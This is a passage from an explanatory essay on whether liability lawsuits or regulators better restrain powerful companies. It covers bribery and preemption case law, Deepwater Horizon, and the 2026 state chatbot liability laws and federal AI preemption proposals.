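Suing the official personally is no easier. If a federal employee carelessly injures someone at work, a 1988 law normally makes the United States the defendant instead of the employee, and the government can then claim immunity. The remaining option is criminal law, which only prosecutors can enforce.

Federal bribery law makes it a crime to give an official something of value in exchange for influence over an official act. A separate offence covers rewarding an official for such an act without a prior deal. Both require a link to something the official did or would do. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1999), a trade association had given the Secretary of Agriculture about $5,900 worth of tennis tickets, luggage, meals and other gifts while it had business before his department. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to connect the gifts to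 a particular official act, and that seeking his general goodwill was not enough. Ethics rules forbid many such gifts, but an official's employer often deals with violations.

A job can also be a bribe, and federal law separately bars officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, discussed a job with Boeing while she was handling its contracts. She pleaded guilty in 2004 and received a nine-month prison sentence. She also admitted that she had favoured Boeing in several negotiations. Prosecutors could show that she had discussed a particular job, but they would have had no such evidence against the patent examiners whom Tabakovic and Wollmann studied, who were lenient towards firms that had not yet hired them and sometimes never did. An official who goes easy on an industry in the hope of a future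 job there has usually committed no crime.

Bribery law also does not cover an official who simply comes to see things as the industry does. A law that did would be dangerous, because prosecutors could use it against any official whose opinions they disliked. There are good reasons for the gap between bribery and capture, and for much of the protection for lobbying, so the gap would be hard to close by making more conduct illegal.

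### What courts can correct in an agency's rules

When an agency formally changes a rule, the people affected can usually ask a court to review the change. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The car industry had waged what the Supreme Court called "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Court ruled that the cancellation was "arbitrary and capricious", mainly because the agency had given no good reason for not requiring airbags alone. The government issued a new version of the requirement the next year.

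This kind of review can overturn a captured decision without proof of capture. The agency must give reasons that fit the evidence and the statute, and a decision made to please an industry may lack them. Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of the law. Barbara Smiley lost her case against Citibank partly because the Supreme Court deferred to the bank's regulator, but the Court ended that form of deference in 2024. But companies can use the same change to challenge strict safety rules, so it doesn't clearly help the public against industry.

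Companies also have easier access to this kind of review. Anyone who sues over a rule must show a concrete injury. A heater company forced to pay for a test can easily do so, while a neighbour whose risk of fire has risen slightly may struggle. If the court finds the agency's reasoning poor, it often sends the decision back to the agency, which can reach the same result with a better explanation if it still favours the industry.

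The remedy could become narrower still. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether federal judges may strike down agency rules for everyone, rather than only for those who sued. A court can easily excuse one company from a rule, but it is much harder to see how it could bring back the shut-off test for a single neighbour.

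Courts reviewing an agency's decision normally judge the reasons the agency gave, using the documents it relied on, and look for its real motives only if there is strong evidence of bad faith. In an unusual case in 2019, the Supreme Court called the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census "contrived" and rejected it. But a judge can reject an official reason without finding the real one.

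Carpenter, in his essay for ProMarket, explains why judges are poorly suited to finding capture. They can tell whether an agency has departed from its statute, but the cause might be industry pressure, lack of money or an honest mistake. A judge also usually sees one decision, while capture in Carpenter's sense is a pattern. Expert witnesses might not help much, because Carpenter thinks that even statisticians and economists trained in cost-benefit analysis usually lack the training to measure capture, and that universities' reliance on money from government and companies raises doubts about their independence. This is partly why he is drawn to inspectors general.

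### Deepwater Horizon and the Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. Liability worked about as well as anyone could expect. BP, which was drilling the well, waived a $75 million federal cap on some damages. It pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes in a deal that included $4 billion in criminal payments, and later agreed to pay federal, state and local governments up to $20.8 billion. By early 2018 it estimated its total costs at about $65 billion. A federal judge found BP grossly negligent and divided the blame among BP (67%), the rig's owner Transocean (30%) and the contractor Halliburton (3%).

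The judge assigned none of the blame to the Minerals Management Service, though it had clearly failed as a regulator. A presidential commission reported in 2011 that the agency had lacked money and expertise, and that its job of raising revenue from drilling had competed with its job of ensuring safety. Shortly before the explosion, the crew misread a negative pressure test, which checks whether a well is properly sealed. The agency's rules did not require this test or explain how to do it.

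There were also signs of improper influence. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one of the agency's revenue programmes had taken gifts from oil companies. A second report, published weeks after the explosion, described an inspector in Louisiana who had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company. Neither report showed that this conduct caused the spill.

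Politicians changed the agency largely in response to public anger about the spill, and lawsuits played little part. On 19 May 2010, while oil was still flowing and long before BP had settled with anyone in court, the Interior Secretary ordered the agency split into three bodies, separating safety enforcement from leasing and revenue collection. Its director left the following week, and that October the department made negative pressure tests compulsory.

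The $65 billion that the Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP gave every offshore driller a strong reason to avoid another blowout, but it did not protect the new safety rules from politics. The Interior Department tightened its rules on controlling wells in 2016, relaxed some of them in 2019, and restored some of those in 2023. BP had paid or set aside most of the money by 2019. Nobody could have used BP's liability for the spill to challenge the weaker rules. Opponents had to argue that the department's reasoning was unlawful.

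### When lawsuits over harm expose a regulator

Defenders of liability can reply that a lawsuit can expose capture without punishing it. A victim who sues over an injury can demand the company's files, which may reveal its dealings with officials. Voters and legislators can then act against the capture, even if the court cannot. Bilott's case against DuPont worked partly in this way, since it gave the EPA evidence that the company had withheld.

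Lawsuits over Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, came closer to exposing capture itself. People with cancer sued the company, and in 2017 a federal judge released some of its internal emails. In one from 2015, a Monsanto manager described a call with Jess Rowland, an EPA official who worked on the agency's cancer review of the weedkiller's main ingredient. According to the manager, Rowland said he should get a medal if he could "kill" a separate review that another federal agency was planning. The plaintiffs obtained this email only because they were suing over their illnesses.

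The email is troubling, but it is one company employee's account of one conversation. The other agency published a draft review in 2019, and the EPA continued to find that the ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer. In 2022, after environmental and farmworker groups challenged that finding, a federal appeals court set it aside because the EPA had not followed its own guidelines on assessing cancer risk. The court did not have to decide whether Monsanto had influenced the EPA. The separate injury suits helped make the relationship between them public.

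Such disclosure depends on what the injury case is about. The neighbour can demand documents that bear on whether the heater company was careless, but a judge may see its lobbying as irrelevant. The company could make it relevant by arguing that it had followed the agency's rules, because the neighbour could then try to show that the company had helped write them. A company with something to hide therefore has a reason not to rely on that defence.

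The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, even someone who has suffered no injury, request federal records and sue if an agency wrongly withholds them. This is one of the few legal claims a person can bring over suspected capture before any harm occurs. But agencies may withhold many documents about their internal deliberations, and the Act does not cover the company's own files or unrecorded conversations.

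Exposure also has to lead to political action. The Deepwater Horizon spill was on television for months, and the government reorganised the agency within weeks. A hidden or gradual harm attracts less attention, and politicians who want to act on what a lawsuit reveals will still face the industry that influenced the regulator.

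## How companies shape the liability rules that apply to them

The legislators whom an industry lobbies over safety rules also write the rules on lawsuits, so a company that loses in court can ask them to change the law before the next case. This weakens Premise 4 of the case for relying on liability, which is that companies do not control the rules on lawsuits.

### Ways a statute can weaken liability

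A liability shield is a legal rule that caps, sets conditions on or removes a company's duty to pay for harm. Legislatures can adopt several kinds, and they can also choose not to let victims enforce a new statute. Suppose again that a faulty heater app burns down a neighbour's house, causing $1 million of harm.

| Method | How it works | Effect on the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Damages cap | Limits what a court can award | With a $250,000 cap, she recovers a quarter of her loss |
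| Immunity | Bars a type of claim | She recovers nothing, however careless the company was |
| Compliance defence | Protects a company that followed official rules | She loses if the app met the agency's standard, even a weak one |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces state law | She loses if federal law displaces her state negligence claim |
| Conditional safe harbour | Protects a company that does something in return, such as passing an audit | She loses if the company did its part |
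| Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Leaves violations of a statute to officials | She can't sue under the statute, but can usually still sue for negligence |

A liability cap gives a rich company the same incentives as one that couldn't afford to pay full damages. Under strict liability, the $20,000 shut-off test saves a company money only if it could lose more than about $286,000 in a fire. If liability is capped at $250,000, even a company worth billions would save money by skipping the test.

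Leaving enforcement to the attorney general is the mildest of these methods because it usually takes away no rights the neighbour already had. But she loses the chance to rely on a clear statutory duty, and one public office decides which violations to pursue.

### When official approval blocks a lawsuit

A compliance defence is especially dangerous when a regulator has been captured, because a single weak rule lets the company avoid both strict regulation and liability. Suppose the heater company is strictly liable for fires, but a statute protects it from liability if it passes the agency's shut-off test. It spends $20,000 on the test and owes nothing for the remaining fires. If it persuades the agency to accept a signed form instead, it saves the $20,000, and the neighbours' average loss rises from $30,000 to $100,000. Without the defence, the company would have to pay for those losses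 itself, so the weaker rule would save it nothing.

A single clause in a federal law can block lawsuits over a product. In 1996 a doctor treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter above the pressure limit on its label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. He sued over its design and labelling, both of which the FDA had approved. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose any "requirement" on a device that differs from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled against Riegel by eight votes to one, holding that a negligence or strict liability claim imposes such a requirement.

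Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene in 2000 after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out the method. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Congress had never added a preemption clause for prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA.

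The FDA had tried to give drug manufacturers the protection from state lawsuits that Congress had not. In 2000 it proposed a rule on drug labels and stated that the rule would not preempt state law. When it finished the rule in 2006, it claimed in a new introduction that its approval of a label did override many state lawsuits. The Court gave this claim no weight, partly because the FDA had never invited comment on it. The Court also observed that the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers knew more about them. Courts may therefore reject an agency's change of position in an industry's favour, but the industry doesn't need the agency's support if Congress has already written a preemption clause into the law.

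*Riegel* covers only devices that went through the FDA's full approval process, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 devices that way and cleared 3,148 by a quicker route that gives companies much less protection from lawsuits. Patients can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's own requirements. If a regulator has examined a product this closely and honestly, there is a reasonable case against letting a jury overrule it. But the clause protects the company just as well if the examination was poor.

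The wording of a preemption clause can determine whether people can sue under state law, even if the clause doesn't mention lawsuits. A federal boating statute barred states from enforcing their own safety "law or regulation". In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man whose wife had died after being struck by a boat's propeller sued the engine's maker for not fitting a guard. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead, because "law or regulation" most naturally meant statutes and agency rules, and another clause preserved common-law claims. Whether a bill to preempt state AI laws would block negligence suits may likewise depend on whether it uses the word "requirement" and whether it includes a clause preserving those suits.

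### What the nuclear and gun industries obtained

In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants because no insurer would cover the worst accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's total liability at $560 million per accident, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. Congress said it wanted to protect the public and encourage the new industry. Congress has since replaced most of the government's share with a pool to which every reactor owner must contribute after a large accident. The pool and the plant's own insurance now provide about $16 billion. For the most serious accidents, companies must also give up some of their usual defences, so victims need not prove carelessness.

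In return for the cap, victims of a nuclear accident can therefore count on a large fund that no single company could have provided, and federal inspectors oversee every plant. Congress meant the Act to last ten years, until private insurers could take over, but in 2024 it renewed the Act for another 40.

Gun makers gave up much less in exchange for protection from lawsuits. From 1998 more than 30 cities and counties sued them, arguing that careless marketing and distribution supplied criminals with guns. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns and ended many already in court. Its supporters argued that a company should not pay for a stranger's crime, and that cities were using lawsuits to impose rules that legislatures had rejected. The Act has exceptions for defective guns and for companies that knowingly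 break laws on sales or marketing. Families of victims of the Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting used the second exception to reach a $73 million settlement with Remington's insurers in 2022.

The gun law is the clearer warning for premise 4. The industry obtained it within seven years of the first city lawsuits, before those suits produced a large final judgment. Congress had also excluded guns from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority in 1972, so nobody could argue that a federal safety regulator would take the place of lawsuits. The argument that manufacturers should not be liable for strangers' crimes has some force, and AI developers now make a similar one about people who misuse their models.

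### The chatbot bills of 2026

Early in 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska considered very similar bills on chatbots. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares them with a law Oregon passed that March. All of them covered matters such as telling users that a chatbot is not human, responding to suicidal users and protecting children from sexual content, but the six bills were easier on companies than Oregon's law in several ways.

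All the bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which might have excluded popular products from Meta and Google. The bills also restricted victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, warned that attorneys general often lack the staff and have to ask legislators for money. The rules for children applied only if a company had fairly definite knowledge of a user's age. Arizona's covered only minors with an account, so a child using a chatbot without one would have had no extra protection.

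Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who had written the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". He also objected that companies can't verify a child's age without invading users' privacy, which is a real drawback of the stricter rule.

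Companies have reason to care about these details. According to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026), a father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and then kill himself.

By September, 12 states had laws on companion chatbots, including all of the six except Arizona. The industry evidently didn't get the same terms in every state. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all the laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business or other narrow uses. Most require "reasonable measures" to protect children. Connecticut's goes further and forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it was capable of certain harmful interactions.

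Companies may accept some liability to avoid a rule that would stop them from selling a product. In 2025 California considered two bills. SB 243 let injured users sue, and AB 1064 would have restricted the chatbots companies could offer to children. LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025) reports that technology groups preferred SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

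### How Colorado's bill became law

Colorado's bill, HB26-1263, caused the most public argument. Cynthia Montoya testified in March about the death of her 13-year-old daughter Juliana, who killed herself after long exchanges with chatbots, according to Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*. After the bill passed the Senate, Montoya asked Governor Jared Polis to veto it. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* repeats critics' claim that Google's lobbyists wrote the bill. The group campaigns against large technology companies and offers no documents to support the claim. Polis signed the bill on 29 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

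The original text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) made a violation a deceptive trade practice for the attorney general to enforce, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. Colorado's consumer protection statute otherwise allows up to $20,000. A clause in the bill also excluded companies that only supplied the underlying AI system to a chatbot's operator from any new liability, but left existing claims against them intact.

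Legislators then amended the bill. At first, it applied the rules for children only if an operator knew or was reasonably certain that a user was a minor. The final law also requires operators to estimate users' ages, according to the official summary (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). The original bill exempted chatbot features inside almost any other software. A Senate committee narrowed this exemption to exclude features of social media platforms and features designed to simulate emotional companionship (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, 2026). Lawyers still expect disputes about the remaining exemptions. *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (Fox and Shah, 2026) suggests that they may come to define the law.

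Parents were angriest about a change to the standard for stopping chatbots from producing sexual content for children. The original bill required "reasonable measures", while the final law requires "technically feasible" ones. Lori Schott, whose daughter killed herself after becoming addicted to social media, called this a "get-out-of-jail card" (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). She fears that companies will decide for themselves what is feasible. The sponsors replied that they had borrowed the language from rules for landlords and for companies that hold consumers' data.

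The new wording is not obviously weaker, because "feasible" may cover any measure that is possible, while "reasonable" covers only measures that are worth their cost. In a 1981 case brought by American textile companies against limits on cotton dust, the Supreme Court read "feasible" in the workplace safety statute to mean "capable of being done", and held that the agency did not have to weigh costs against benefits. A Colorado court could read the chatbot law the same way. But someone would still have to show what was technically possible, and the company would have most of the evidence.

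Schott also said that the words protect companies from all legal consequences, which overstates their effect. The official summary mentions neither a right for victims to sue under the law nor a bar on ordinary negligence claims, and compliance would not normally be a complete defense to those claims.

Enforcement of the statute will depend heavily on the attorney general. The legislature's nonpartisan analysts expect the law to add only a "minimal" workload for the state (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note*, 2026). They may expect companies to comply, but their estimate does not suggest a large enforcement campaign. But attorneys general can win more than any single victim could. Colorado's Phil Weiser worked on a $17 billion settlement between Meta and 47 states, and in October he stood beside parents calling for a stronger law.

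### Did Google capture the Colorado law?

The Colorado law is a good case for applying Carpenter and Moss's test of whether an industry deliberately and repeatedly moved policy away from the public interest. The answer depends first on what the law is compared with. Colorado previously had no such rules for chatbots, so the law moved policy towards protecting children. It moved policy away from that goal only when compared with a stricter law, such as Oregon's or the one that parents wanted.

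There is fair evidence that Google had some influence on the bill. Wilson cites reporting by NPR, the American public radio network, that the company helped shape it. The similar wording in six states suggests coordination, and Google had a clear interest in limiting claims over chatbots. In June 2026, Google published a list of chatbot rules it wanted in federal law. The list included disclaimers, a ban on rewards that keep children engaged, and a procedure for users who mention self-harm, and Colorado's law has versions of all three.

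But other people wanted those rules too. Colorado General Assembly records show that the state's parent-teacher association, a consumer health group and a coalition against sexual assault testified for the bill in the House. So did Jaisimha, who had criticised the group of bills to Transformer. Healthier Colorado, the advocacy group that led the campaign, told Wilson that it had consulted mental health providers and teenagers as well as technology companies, and pushed for more than it got. Both sides also commonly supply legislators with text. In January 2026 three consumer and children's groups published their own model bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which they wrote to survive the industry's legal challenges.

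The public evidence therefore shows influence but does not establish capture. Nobody has shown that Google obtained an exemption the sponsors would otherwise have left out, or that it knew the exemption would harm children. The case for capture would be much stronger if drafts containing Google's edits were found and the bills used the same words, especially in several states. Under Shapiro's looser standard, the pattern across the six states is already a good reason to look for such drafts.

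### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Some proposals would give AI developers legal protection if they accept outside oversight. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The bill did not pass that year.

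Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a narrower version of the trade. Government would license several private bodies, and each developer could choose whether to join one. The body would check that the developer met a "heightened standard of care". In return, the developer could not be sued in tort over customers' misuse of its models. It could still face other claims, including those under civil rights and consumer protection statutes.

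Ball prefers this arrangement to a single government regulator because he doubts an agency could adapt quickly enough, and he also has political objections to putting one in charge. Competing bodies could try different methods and learn from each other. Because joining is voluntary, they would have to offer developers something better than the present system. Ball wants the bodies to oversee whole companies rather than individual models, since models change almost weekly and a company's general approach to safety may matter more than any one release.

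Voluntary membership also limits what a certifier can demand. Take the AI company that skips a worthwhile $50 million precaution because its expected liability is only $42 million. If all the harm comes from misuse, protection from liability is worth $42 million to the company. A certifier that required the precaution would be asking it to spend $8 million more than that, so a company that cared only about money would not join. The scheme can't easily make up for weak liability, because companies join out of fear of liability. Customers or insurers might give them another reason to join by insisting on a certificate.

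A lenient certifier could leave the public less safe than liability alone would. Suppose another company could pay damages in full and expected to be held liable, so it would take the $50 million precaution without certification. If a certifier offered the same protection for a $5 million audit, the company would buy the audit and skip the precaution, saving $45 million and exposing the public to $100 million of expected harm.

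Competition between certifiers makes this outcome more likely, since developers can choose the least demanding one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom" and relies on government to authorise and oversee the certifiers. This could work if the officials are independent and well informed. However, it also brings back the risk of regulatory capture, because a developer would gain a great deal from persuading those officials to tolerate a lax certifier, and people harmed by the developer could no longer bypass the officials by suing.

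Victims of misuse would also have to seek compensation from the user. A fraudster who used a model to steal from thousands of people may be impossible to find, or may have spent the money.

### The case for limiting liability

Investors have made a fuller case for limits on liability. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has a direct interest because it funds AI start-ups. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a16z accepts that people who use AI to do harm should not escape responsibility, and argues that its own funds would suffer if the public distrusted AI. But it wants courts to presume that the user, not the developer, is liable for unlawful output that the user requested. It also suggests caps on damages, a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release, and enforcement by officials instead of private litigants for harms related to AI development.

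One argument for a single national liability rule is that small companies find it hard to follow fifty different state regimes. This is a good argument for uniformity, but it doesn't justify a weak rule, because Congress could make every developer strictly liable and the rule would be just as uniform.

Another reason to limit liability is that juries may misjudge the balance between a product's benefits and harms. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Riegel* that a jury sees the person a device injured, while "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court". The same could happen with a chatbot that helps a million lonely people and harms a few. However, judges can reduce excessive awards, and a legislature could tell juries to consider a product's benefits without capping what victims receive.

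Some evidence supports the argument about innovation. American manufacturers delivered more than 17,000 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, though recessions and a glut of used planes also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna, which had stopped making small piston planes in 1986, soon resumed production. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that accidents became less likely once a plane passed the age limit, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect to recover damages from the manufacturer.

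That finding supports limits on liability where users control much of the risk. It applies less well to people who never chose the product. It is also weaker evidence about how carefully companies design new products, because the planes were already 18 years old. The aviation law makes an exception for a manufacturer that deceived the FAA about safety. A similar exception in an AI law would stop a company that hid a danger, as DuPont did with PFOA, from using the deadline to avoid liability.

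a16z presents its limits mainly as help for start-ups, but caps may help the largest companies more. A start-up with $10 million gains little protection from a $100 million cap, since it could never have paid that much anyway. A company with $100 billion gains a lot. The start-up might still pay less for insurance. a16z also cites the federal vaccine injury programme as a model, but that programme pays injured people from a tax on vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A cap by itself would pay them nothing extra.

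### Federal drafts that would override the states

A single federal statute could protect AI companies more than any number of state bills, but they have struggled to get one. Several large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill.

Shorter and more balanced versions followed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preemption as covering state laws on AI development. After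 *Riegel* and *Sprietsma*, the clause's exact wording would determine whether it also blocks negligence suits over AI development.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, describes a plan that three senators were discussing by September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of the new duty. If they could not, and the bill also displaced state negligence claims, the public would depend entirely for protection on the officials who decided which models to block.

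The talks had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October that would instead make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. No news of a vote on any of these plans had appeared by early December 2026.

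Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a different kind of federal system, in which an industry-funded organisation would set and enforce safety standards for the most advanced models and a government agency could veto its decisions. The organisation's board would include industry representatives and independent directors. Auditors would let companies respond to problems before finalising their reports, which they would then submit confidentially.

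Confidentiality would protect security secrets, but it could make it harder for victims to learn what a developer knew. If Congress made compliance with the organisation's standards a defence in court, AI companies would help write the rules that protected them from lawsuits. A statute could avoid both problems by letting courts order the release of audit reports and treating compliance only as evidence of care.

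### Europe's two directives

The European Union dropped one liability law for AI and strengthened another. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove a company was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, required them to presume that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

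Industry groups had argued that the directive would duplicate other laws. Axel Voss, the German member leading the European Parliament's work on it, protested that the withdrawal would benefit large technology companies. But some governments and other members of Parliament had also doubted that the directive was needed, so its failure is weak evidence of industry control.

The EU kept the new Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in December 2026. It makes software subject to strict liability and ends an option that let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective products at €70 million or more. It mainly covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm. Such applicants were among the people the withdrawn directive was meant to help.

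The new directive also treats official rules very differently from the American device law. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, courts presume that it was defective. But following the rules protects a company from liability only if the rules required the defect. If a captured European regulator accepted a signed form in place of the shut-off test, the neighbour could still sue and argue that a heater app that can't turn off a heater is defective.

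## What changes when the company is very large and wealthy

Premise 5 holds that lawsuits restrain the largest companies as well as ordinary ones. Wealth helps in that a rich company is less likely to be judgment-proof and is an attractive target for lawyers who work for a share of the award. But it also pays for better lawyers, more lobbyists and larger political donations.

As American companies grew richer in the late 19th century, the United States came to rely less on lawsuits and more on regulation. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, the Harvard economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) point out that regulators took over much of the courts' work between 1887 and 1917, in areas such as railway prices and food safety. If ability to pay were all that mattered, the country should have relied more on lawsuits as companies grew richer. Glaeser and Shleifer explain the change by what it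 would cost a company to defeat each system.

### The cost of defeating a court or an agency

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a company that faces a penalty can pay it or spend money to escape it, for example by delaying a trial, attacking an official's character, supporting a politician's opponents or paying bribes. Glaeser and Shleifer call all of this subverting justice, although some of it is legal. A company never loses more than the cost of escape, so raising the penalty above that cost adds no deterrence.

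Suppose a precaution costs $4 million and removes a 10% chance of an accident. The company has a financial reason to take it only if an accident would cost the company at least $40 million, because 10% of $40 million is $4 million. If the company can defeat the resulting lawsuit by spending $30 million, an accident will cost it at most $30 million, and a 10% chance of that loss has an expected cost of at most $3 million. The company therefore skips the precaution, even if a court would have awarded $1 billion.

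Inspectors can fine a company for missing precautions before an accident happens. If they catch them half the time, an $8 million fine will deter the company unless it can sway the agency for less than that. Regulation can work even if inspectors are no more honest than judges, because the company gains less by escaping a small fine than by escaping a huge damages award.

The better system is the one that costs more to influence relative to the penalty needed to deter the company. If swaying the agency costs $10 million, only regulation deters the company, even though influencing the court would cost three times as much. If swaying the agency cost $5 million and defeating the case cost $50 million, only liability would deter it.

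A larger company has to spend more on precautions and can cause larger accidents, but the cost of defeating a case may stay about the same. In the table, defeating a case costs $30 million and swaying the agency costs $10 million, regardless of the company's size.

| Cost of the precaution | Damages needed to deter | Fine needed to deter | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20 million | $4 million | Either |
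| $4 million | $40 million | $8 million | The fine only |
| $6 million | $60 million | $12 million | Neither alone |

If a company can defeat either system, Glaeser and Shleifer think the best policy may be to do nothing, since rules would only lead it to spend money on escaping them. But the journal version, *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), also considers using litigation and regulation together. The company in the bottom row would rather pay a $9 million fine than spend $10 million swaying the agency, and would rather pay $25 million in damages than spend $30 million defeating the case. Facing both, it expects to lose $7 million if it skips the precaution, so it spends $6 million on the precaution instead. Litigation and regulation can therefore work together even when neither works alone, provided that swaying the agency doesn't also make the lawsuit easier to defeat. A law that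 treated compliance with the agency's rules as a complete defence would remove the benefit of combining them.

The model also depends on when the company spends the money. The 2001 paper describes an investment made before any accident, but its formulas fit a company that pays only once it faces a penalty. A company that had to spend $30 million on lawyers and lobbyists in advance would take the $4 million precaution instead. With 20 such products, however, the precautions would cost $80 million, and the company would save money by spending the $30 million if it could defeat every claim that way. Regulation might then lose its advantage too, because a company that has already paid for influence over an agency can use it against small fines as well as large ones.

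### Big business and the courts before 1914

In 1832, a large but incomplete survey found only 106 American manufacturers with more than $100,000 in assets. By 1917, 278 firms had more than $20 million each. Charles Eliot observed in 1888 that one Boston railway of modest size employed three times as many people as the Massachusetts state government.

Glaeser and Shleifer argue that courts built for disputes between farmers and small firms could not cope with very large, wealthy companies. Industrialists influenced the choice of judges through the party organisations that nominated judges. They also hired better lawyers, who could delay a case for years, and some bribed judges, jurors and legislators. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie Railroad, each used friendly judges to block the other, until Gould won by paying larger bribes to more of New York's legislators.

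By one estimate cited by Glaeser and Shleifer, the families of workers killed on the job received about eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), New York's highest court limited a railway's liability for a fire to the adjacent house, partly on the grounds that no private fortune could cover more. Under that rule, the neighbour in the heater example might have recovered nothing, because the fire reached her house through someone else's.

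The historical evidence supports Glaeser and Shleifer's claim that companies often escaped paying for harm, but it is less clear that they did so by influencing the courts. Some of the best stories of such influence come from campaigning journalists hostile to the companies. The legal rules themselves also favoured employers, because an injured worker usually lost if he or a colleague had been careless. Glaeser and Shleifer say the exact mechanism doesn't matter for their argument, but it matters for the remedy, because a legislature can correct a bad legal rule without creating an agency. Many states did so through workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries whoever was at fault and so were closer to strict liability than to safety regulation.

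Courts also resisted the new regulation. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. A regulator therefore offers little protection against hostile courts if those courts can overrule it.

Glaeser and Shleifer accept that industries later captured many of the regulators. They suggest that concern shifted from corrupt judges to captured agencies as the country became more orderly. By the end of the 20th century, juries awarded so much that some companies sought regulation to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to Shleifer's later work, argues that companies can subvert both courts and agencies, so neither is always the better choice. That is consistent with the model, in which the better choice depends on the costs of influence, which nobody has measured for today's technology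 companies.

### What wealth buys in a lawsuit

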